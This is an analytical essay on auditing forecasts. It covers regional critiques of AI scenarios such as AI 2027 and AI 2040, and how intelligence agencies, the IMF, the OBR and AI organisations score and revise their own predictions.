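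The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) lists African civil society organisations, Asian business leaders and South American environmental groups among the people who challenged its assumptions. The foreword doesn't name any assumption that changed. Treverton thinks the report should have examined more "wild cards", such as a sudden collapse of Russia, so consulting widely doesn't guarantee that unlikely events will be included.

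### Scenarios from Brussels

The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations recorded its changes more clearly. It invited 20 outside experts to comment on its AI scenarios. In one scenario, the team had assumed that an AI arms race between America and China would end in open conflict. The experts offered a different assumption about how states behave, and the team added a second ending in which states act more cautiously and the world stays divided for a long time. The centre had decided not to give probabilities, so the feedback didn't change any.

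The team also wrote a new ending for its scenario of very fast progress, in which capable developers are spread across more countries. It made this change in response to Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, not to the expert panel. An auditor who credited the panel with every revision would overstate its influence.

The panel wasn't very independent of American forecasting. It included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Davidson, whose takeoff model is described above. The centre also generally used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own. It thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, for contributing several experts, but doesn't list Concordia as the affiliation of any of the 18 people it names. So readers can't tell how much the panel knew about China.

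European authors may also be too hopeful about Europe. In one scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a single EU country's top AI company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025. No European company came that close. The scenario has no stated likelihood, so this isn't a failed forecast, and in another of the team's scenarios Europe stalls because of internal divisions.

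*Europe 2031*, a separate scenario, is about Europe's dependence on foreign AI. In the story, whoever controls the best models can dictate terms to countries that rent them. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe build data centres quickly and work with American providers in return for guaranteed access to leading models.

Critics reply that these data centres would still run American chips and models, which could deepen the dependence. They also argue that Europe's position outside both camps can be a strength, because it is a rich market, has better relations with America and China than they have with each other, and is home to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines both countries' chip industries need. The critics consider ASML Europe's strongest source of leverage, although in the scenario it is a liability that Washington moves to seize.

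Their objection adds Europe's bargaining power as a factor, but it hasn't led to a revised forecast that anyone could score. An auditor could ask both sides to forecast how long European companies will have to wait for the best American models in 2027. Both sides can cite one recent episode. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* reports that the American government temporarily blocked exports of Anthropic's Mythos model, then lifted the block because it feared losing its lead to China. The block supports the warning about dependence, while the reversal suggests that customers gain from having a Chinese alternative.

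Both sides in this dispute want a stronger Europe. An auditor who invited only one of them would get a misleading idea of the European view.

### An African model of the world in 2050

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS Africa) is a research organisation whose African Futures and Innovation programme models the world to 2050. It focuses mainly on Africa's development, which depends heavily on whether the international system stays stable. In its business-as-usual forecast, China's economy is 22% larger than America's in 2050, compared with 60% larger in a scenario called "World@War". A difference of only about 1.1 percentage points a year in China's growth relative to America's would produce that gap over 24 years.

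ISS Africa admits that it underestimated the pace of AI in its scenarios, and that "World@War" doesn't properly allow for AI systems outside human control. It is updating the scenarios, but the article gives no new figures, so readers can't yet tell how much AI changes the forecast.

ISS Africa argues that near-parity is probably a prerequisite for controlling AI, whereas American writers often treat a large American lead as the safest outcome. Its reasoning is that the United States used nuclear weapons only while no other country had them, and the superpowers negotiated limits once both did. That is one historical case, and states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, 19 years after the first Soviet bomb test and six years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If AI follows the same pattern, parity could come many years before effective controls.

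The African article takes its 2027 date for AI that improves itself from an unnamed forecast whose description matches *AI 2027*. If that is the source, the article is not independent evidence on timelines, and the two dates should count as one piece of evidence. The author also treats OpenAI as a developer of open systems, although its main products are closed. Critics far from Silicon Valley can be freer of its assumptions, but they may also know less about its companies.

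### Chinese responses to *AI 2027*

Most published Chinese responses to *AI 2027* didn't try to find its weak points, even though it casts China as the rival. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays, including more than 20 on *AI 2027*. It finds that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described. Only 60% of those on *AI 2027* mentioned competition between America and China.

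*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, by jeanne_ and eeeee, describes the first reactions to the AI 2027 scenario on Chinese-language platforms, including a few criticisms. In one of the fullest early responses, Liu Wei wrote on his blog that he thought the scenario had overlooked limits on energy and data. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, Hu Yiming questioned its assumptions about how hard AI is to control and objected to its hostile picture of China. Zhang Shengwu thought geopolitical instability could disrupt its timeline.

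Liu's factors were reasonable, but Western critics had raised them too, so they weren't an independent local contribution. Zhang's objection is about how states behave, but it could change a forecast date only with an estimate of which way the date should move and by how much. Liu also left out the ending in which people keep control of AI, and a critic who has read only half a scenario may find omissions that aren't there.

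These responses don't seem to have changed the forecast. The AI Futures Project says its later revisions came from corrections to its model and new evidence about AI progress.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that more and more Chinese AI scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI. But they expect human-level intelligence to require interaction with the physical world, so they don't foresee a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If they're right, an auditor should watch China's robots and physical-world data as well as the giant computing cluster that *AI 2027* describes.

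This account differs from Di's, in which China puts practical applications ahead of AGI. Both could be true, since a government can favour applications while its scientists pursue something more ambitious. But an auditor who consulted only one account would expect a different reaction from Beijing to an American breakthrough than an auditor who consulted only the other.

Economists have added demand as another factor. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that China can't lead an AI industrial revolution because of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation. Asia Society provides some support, finding that text models and general assistants earn little in China, so Chinese companies increasingly depend on foreign customers. A forecaster who assumed that China's huge home market could replace sales lost to a foreign ban on Chinese models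 would underestimate the damage. Neither source gives a revised probability that China will lead, which would first require a definition of "lead".

In February 2026 the American firm Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI causes mass layoffs of office workers and a collapse in consumer spending by 2028. In Chen's parody, *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, China comes through the same wave of AI unharmed. Although the parody isn't a forecast, it suggests that an auditor should ask which effects in Citrini's scenario depend on the structure of the American economy.

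### The missing countries in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*'s plan for slowing AI development relies on a deal between America and China. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as peripheral. Those countries have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions. The plan also puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which he thinks treats both hosts as merely convenient locations.

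A forecaster can include this factor by giving each country a probability of joining. If the plan needs all four countries, each has a 90% chance of joining, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four join is about 66%. The chance would be higher if American pressure pushed them toward the same decision.

The authors were already pessimistic. According to Friedman, their individual estimates of the chance that the plan happens range from 3% to 15%, and they put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2–8% chance that the plan happens and works for a decade. The auditor should find out whether the 48% already includes trouble with other countries, because lowering the estimate again for that trouble would count the same risk twice. The authors have not published a revision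 of either figure in response to the objection.

People outside a country can notice that a plan omits it, but a Korean or Dutch official would know better what their own government might demand and how long negotiations would take.

### Do regionally mixed panels forecast better?

People trained in different regions have given very different forecasts. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 30 years, or by about 2046. For those who had been undergraduates in North America, it was 74 years, or about 2090.

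This is now mainly of historical interest. It doesn't show which group was more accurate, because neither date has arrived, though progress since then fits the earlier one better. The gradings of the survey's shorter-term milestones described above combined everyone's answers. Someone with the individual responses could score the regions separately, though many of the people educated in Asia may have been working in America when they answered.

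Current panels also make comparison difficult. The respondents to the AI Digest and Carlini surveys came mainly from an English-speaking audience interested in AI. The Centre for Future Generations sought geographical diversity but acknowledges that it may have missed some perspectives, partly because some experts didn't have time to take part.

No published study appears to have tested whether regionally mixed panels score better on AI questions. The statistical argument gives a good reason to expect some improvement, but how much depends on correlations that nobody seems to have measured.

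A test would need many questions. Suppose that adding a regional group improves the combined forecast's Brier score by 0.01 on average, and that the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.05 from one question to the next. Researchers would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more if the questions share causes.

### How to run a regional review

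A regional review should begin with the original forecasters and the new group answering the same questions before either sees the other's answers or any draft. The organisers should translate the resolution criteria as well as the questions, since a term such as AGI may mean different things to the two groups.

The council and the Centre for Future Generations both asked outsiders to react to a draft. This helps find mistakes, but it encourages the outsiders to start from the draft's numbers. If seeing a draft raised the correlation between the groups from 0.2 to 0.4, the variance in the example above would be 0.502 instead of 0.402, and half the gain would be lost.

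Next, each critic names the forecast they think is wrong, the factor behind the error and the direction in which the forecast should move. The organisers should invite several people from each region who disagree with one another, so that nobody has to represent their whole region.

The forecasters then record every change and the reason for it. The entries below use invented probabilities.

| Question | Before | Critic's point | Kind of point | After |
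|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leading Chinese company say it has built AGI by the end of 2028? | 15% | Chinese companies use a less demanding definition | Local fact | 30% |
| Will the Netherlands join an American–Chinese AI agreement within a year? | 85% | It would demand concessions first | Assumption about states | 65% |
| Will most secondary schools in Kenya use an AI tutor by 2030? | Not asked | This matters more to Kenyan readers than the date of AGI | Which outcomes matter | 25% |

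The log should include criticisms that the forecasters rejected. If the rejected ones turn out to be right as often as the accepted ones, the forecasters are bad at telling which criticisms to accept.

When the questions resolve, the auditor scores the original group's forecast, the average of the two groups' independent forecasts, and the final forecast after discussion. Comparing these scores shows whether any improvement came from averaging or from the discussion. The Kenyan question has no earlier forecast to compare against, so the auditor should report it as an improvement in coverage.

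The review also needs a control group of additional people from the original region who go through the same steps. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell whether the score improved because the added critics came from a new region or just because more people checked the forecast. The organisers should decide in advance how much weight to give each group.

### Critics have national interests too

A Chinese critic may want to make American export controls look futile, and a European one may want money for European data centres. Some Zhihu users suspected that *AI 2027* was itself an attempt to influence American policy. Such suspicions are sometimes justified, but excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who know much about the subject and would exclude most American forecasters as well.

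Averaging forecasts from groups with opposite interests can help when those interests push errors in opposite directions. If an American group overestimates its country's lead by three months and a Chinese group underestimates it by three, their average is right. If the Chinese group underestimates it by nine, the average is three months too low, which is no better than the American forecast alone. The auditor therefore needs the size and direction of each group's errors on questions about its own country.

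A forecaster's nationality is a poor guide to which way their forecast leans. The Chinese experts who met the National Intelligence Council played down their country's prospects. They may have been modest, wanted to reassure Americans, or believed what they said.

Censorship is a harder problem, because it can remove an opinion from the record. AI Frontiers describes a nearly complete Chinese translation of an essay by Amodei that left out the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. It attributes most such omissions to individual writers and editors, not to state orders. A subject's absence from Chinese publications therefore doesn't show that Chinese experts think it unimportant. Organisers can collect probabilities privately and publish only the group's combined figure, which protects participants and makes it easier for them to answer honestly.

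## How institutions keep score of their own forecasts

Outsiders and volunteers carried out most of the audits described so far, and usually only once. An institution that forecasts every year can make auditing a routine. A working routine has six parts:

- **A dated record that nobody can alter.** Otherwise the forecaster can reword a claim after the event. An institution with secret forecasts can leave a copy with another body.
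- **Numerical probabilities.** The institution can keep them internal if its readers prefer words.
- **A review date fixed in advance.** Without one, reviews tend to follow embarrassing failures or convenient successes.
- **Graders who didn't write the forecast.** They should also have nothing to lose from the result.
- **Publication.** Outsiders need both the forecasts and the grades to check the grading.
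- **A stated change of method afterwards.** If the institution changes nothing, it should explain why.

### Intelligence agencies

*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that American intelligence agencies had never systematically evaluated the accuracy of their estimates. The agencies did check the quality of the reasoning, such as whether a report used all the available sources and expressed uncertainty, and they investigated notable failures. But good reasoning can lead to a wrong forecast, and a review of failures can't show how often the agencies were right.

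Even the grades for reasoning may be unreliable. In *Better Together*, 15 people used the American standards to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but averages across raters were much more reliable, so the study recommends at least three raters per report. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) adds that agencies adopted their standards of good analysis without testing them properly, and that some of these standards may make reports worse.

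Officials have often objected that scoring would take too much work. In 1969 one of them, Abbot Smith, reckoned that nearly 20 years of intelligence estimates contained 25,000 or more judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people, each grading one judgment a day, could keep up. It would take five or six, because 25,000 judgments in 20 years is 1,250 a year and four people working 250 days a year would grade only 1,000. That is still a tiny expense for an intelligence service.

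Friedman and Zeckhauser also think agencies could start scoring their forecasts without changing how they write. American estimates used seven standard terms, from "remote" to "almost certain". If the terms divide the probability scale equally, "likely" covers about 58–72%, and a grader can count it as 65%. Analysts who mean something else could record their own number. The same records would reveal blind spots by showing whether analysts had considered an event, even as unlikely, before it happened.

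#### The Canadian study

A Canadian intelligence unit had already done much of this. Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, had his analysts attach probabilities to their forecasts, such as 10% for "very unlikely". The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, and Barnes began tracking whether the predicted events happened. The psychologist David Mandel writes in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that he met Barnes by chance and offered to do the statistics.

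Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The mean Brier score was 0.074. Using the breakdown explained earlier:

0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

The forecasts had a skill score of 0.69 relative to giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. They were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts were slightly better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

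The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about difficult and important questions.

Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this by making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. Changing 90% to 100% is also dangerous, because a single failure would receive an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own errors.

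The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. This doesn't prove that the analysts were better forecasters, because the two groups answered different questions. The analysts chose what to forecast, and one published example is that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. The study didn't test whether always predicting "no change" would have scored as well on the same questions.

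Two experts from outside the division graded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both graded. But Barnes co-wrote a study of the division he had managed, and he helped classify the forecasts by difficulty and importance. The overall score is therefore more independent than the findings about which forecasts were hard.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good accuracy and underconfidence in a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this work and found that forecasts lost much of their accuracy when readers interpreted the probability words for themselves. An agency that keeps its numeric probabilities internal can therefore score well while its readers get less accurate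 forecasts.

#### Overconfident officials

Other national security officials, by contrast, are overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 officials from over 40 countries, mostly students at military colleges. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Their average Brier score on those statements was about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

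These results don't contradict the Canadian ones. The officials Friedman surveyed answered individually and quickly, while the Canadian analysts specialised in their regions, consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to managers. Nobody has shown which difference matters most. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced the officials' overconfidence, which suggests that even a little feedback could help. Yet Friedman reports that every group he taught was surprised to learn that anyone could collect such data.

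#### Forecasting platforms

The British government's Cosmic Bazaar is an internal website where officials forecast world events and see how they rank for accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports more than 10,000 forecasts since 2020 by 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries, although only about 200 take part regularly. Forecasters use public information. They are also anonymous, so a junior official can disagree with a senior one.

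Cosmic Bazaar uses numerical forecasts and questions with closing dates, but the UK government doesn't publish the results. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the platform a success. Outsiders can see that it has survived and attracted users, but not whether its forecasts are accurate or have changed any decisions.

Earlier American forecasting platforms failed, and Perry World House blames bureaucracy. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed officials and identified three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Publishing the scores would help with that ignorance, but might worsen the bureaucratic politics by embarrassing established analysts.

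It isn't clear that the American intelligence agencies' own prediction market was more accurate than their ordinary reports. A 2018 study compared the two by asking readers to turn the reports' words into probabilities. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these probabilities closely followed the readers' personal opinions. The study may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy instead of the reports', a problem the agencies could have avoided by putting numbers in the reports. After reading the reports, the same people also made personal forecasts, which were marginally more accurate than the market's.

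### The end of Global Trends

On 20 August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that would close the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the Global Trends reports. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), her office would shrink from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300.

Gabbard's reasons, according to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, were that the group had neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote an agenda contrary to all the president's national security priorities.

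Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said some of the report's contents, especially on climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* credits earlier editions with anticipating pandemics and rising migration.

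Neither account settles whether the draft was biased. The fact sheet doesn't quote the draft or specify which standards it broke. Sullivan also had a stake in the report, because much of the work on it took place while he was in office. A panel from outside both administrations could have compared the draft with its sources and published the result.

The fact sheet also combines the charge of breaking analytic standards with the charge of contradicting the president's priorities. An auditor should keep these separate. Only the first is a fault in a forecast, because an accurate forecast can still be unwelcome. A reviewer who works for the president may find it hard to treat the two charges differently.

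Reviewers therefore need protection from pressure as well as distance from the authors. Gabbard's team hadn't written the draft, so it would meet a narrow test of independence, but it answered to an official who could cancel the report and close the unit. Pressure can also make reviews too favourable, because someone who fears dismissal may not give a politically useful forecast the bad grade it deserves. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff to stay silent. Fixed terms, a separate budget and a duty to publish would make such pressure harder to apply.

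The closure also leaves nobody with an obvious duty to grade the long-range forecasts for 2030 and 2040 when they come due, though outsiders still can because the earlier reports are public. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) includes a section on AI but concentrates on the next year. An auditor could grade it sooner, but it can't replace a report that looked 15 to 20 years ahead.

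### Economic forecasters

Economic forecasters can score their forecasts more easily, because official statistics settle most of them within a few years. They have also had scoring routines for longer.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from the staff who make the forecasts. In a 2014 review, the office found little bias in most of the IMF's growth forecasts, including most of those for countries that borrowed from the IMF. But forecasts for high-profile countries with exceptionally large loans tended to be too optimistic. The staff usually corrected these forecasts at the first review of the loan.

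An average over all borrowers would have hidden this bias, which appeared where the IMF had the most at stake. An auditor of an AI company should likewise separate the company's forecasts about its own products from those about the rest of the industry. The office recommended that the IMF learn more systematically from past errors, give its economists better guidance and make old forecasts easier to obtain. The IMF now publishes a database of past forecasts, so outsiders can repeat the check.

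The UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic forecasts, is legally required to assess their accuracy every year. In its October 2017 evaluation report, the OBR acknowledged that it had repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity growth after the financial crisis that did not happen, and said it would lower its assumption. The next month it cut forecast productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, which lowered the expected level of productivity after five years by about 3.4%. Lower productivity means lower tax revenue, so the change also affected how much the government could plan to spend.

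The OBR's routine eventually revealed the bias. Each year's error could have been temporary, so the staff had to decide how many errors were enough to justify a change. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its assumption again, by 0.3 percentage points to 1%, so the 2017 correction had probably been too small. An institution could set a rule in advance, such as reconsidering any assumption that has produced errors in the same direction three years running.

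The OBR's own staff write the evaluations. This is less worrying than it would be for an intelligence agency, because anyone can compare the published forecasts with the official figures. But statisticians keep revising those figures, sometimes for years, so anyone grading the forecasts has to state which version they used.

### AI companies and official AI reports

OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

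The goal had a public deadline, unlike most company forecasts. But OpenAI gave no probability that could be scored, and it judged the result itself despite benefiting from success. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI could argue that interns need help too, and that its definition allows for human direction. A sceptic could respond that a system that needs such help during a day's work can't do a task of several days. The definition doesn't specify how much help is too much, so outsiders can't determine whether OpenAI met the goal.

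OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It still has time to name an outside grader and to publish the tasks, the required success rate and the amount of human help allowed. METR's assessment at Anthropic, described above, shows that a company can let outsiders examine its internal research. But Anthropic's redactions show that giving outsiders access isn't enough to let the public check their conclusions.

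The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which scientists wrote with the backing of many governments, says that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at about its current pace or accelerate rapidly. Nobody can score this range because it covers almost every possible result and gives no probabilities. It may still be an honest description of disagreement among the experts.

The report could preserve that disagreement and still make forecasts that can be graded. Its organisers could choose an index of AI performance, define the three outcomes by how fast the index rises, and ask each contributor for probabilities. If some contributors gave rapid acceleration 5% and others 60%, readers would see how much they disagreed, and graders could later check whose forecasts were closer.

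#### Yearly surveys

Yearly public surveys are the closest thing to a routine for scoring AI forecasts, but their usefulness depends on when the answers can be checked. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports what 447 people from 72 countries expect of the world in ten years. In that survey, 47% expected the United States to lead in technological innovation in 2036, and 44% expected China to. The council has run the survey for four years, so if every edition looked ten years ahead, none can be checked until about 2033.

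Like the LEAP panel's answers about slow and rapid progress, these shares of respondents aren't probabilities. The organisers could ask for probabilities instead, and add questions about the following year so that they could start each new edition by grading the last one's forecasts.

AI Digest's survey about 2025, discussed above, comes closer to the full routine. It had numerical forecasts, a deadline, published answers and a separate organisation, Epoch AI, to analyse the results. But its respondents are a changing group of volunteers with no shared method, so nobody can be held responsible for improving how the forecasts are made. A company or government department could fill that gap by having the same staff answer each year and publishing what they changed in their method.

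The table compares the main institutions with the six parts of the routine. "Unknown" means that public accounts don't settle the point.

| Forecaster | Dated record | Numbers | Fixed review date | Separate graders | Published | Stated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimates, as of 2014 | Yes | Mostly words | No | No | Some estimates, no scores | No |
| Canadian intelligence division | Yes | Internal only | No | Yes, for outcomes | Scores only | Proposed |
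| Cosmic Bazaar | Yes | Yes | When questions close | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| IMF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Recommendations |
| OBR | Yes | Yes | Yearly | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's research intern | Yes | No probability | Goal's deadline | No | Partly | Unknown |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No, for the range | No | No | Range only | No |

The OBR meets most of the conditions partly because the law requires it to review its forecasts. In Canada, by contrast, scoring began because one manager was interested in it.

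### Does scoring make forecasters cautious or vague?

Some analysts think keeping score does harm, and MITRE, an American research organisation, collected their objections. One is that policymakers need early warnings, and analysts who wait until they are confident will warn too late. Another is that focusing on accuracy distracts from the real purpose of analysis, to give policymakers understanding and options. Bobby W. makes a similar argument, comparing analysts to scouts who can describe the opposing team but whose readers want to know the final score.

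The objection about warnings is right if the institution only counts hits and misses. An analyst who warns of ten attacks, one of which happens, would then look wrong nine times. But if the analyst gave each attack a 10% chance, those forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Under a proper scoring rule, analysts can warn early without pretending to be sure.

A strictly proper scoring rule penalises excessive caution, since analysts can expect their best score only by stating what they believe. Managers can undo this incentive by punishing one confident mistake more severely than many timid forecasts. They should therefore judge analysts on many forecasts and compare them only with people who answered similar questions.

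The Canadian results provide some support for both sides. Mandel and Barnes attribute the analysts' underconfidence partly to pressure from managers and readers, and the underconfidence was greater on important questions. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply avoiding commitment by giving probabilities near 50%. Mandel and Barnes think that regular scores could make analysts bolder by showing them how good their judgment is. The study can't test this because it has no data from before the division began recording numerical probabilities.

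Vague forecasts are a harder problem because they can't be scored. Only about two-thirds of the Canadian analysts' 2,315 unconditional forecasts were fully gradable. About 16% used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise to turn into numbers, and another 16% had numbers but ambiguous outcomes. Mandel and Barnes checked whether excluding these forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% worsened the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good.

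An institution can publish its forecasting score together with the share of its forecasts that can be graded. If the score improves while that share falls from 67% to 40%, the forecasters may have learned to avoid being graded. The institution should also have someone outside the team write some of the questions, so that analysts can't protect their scores by forecasting only what is easy. Reports can still include early warnings and explanations that are hard to express as probabilities, and readers can judge their usefulness separately.
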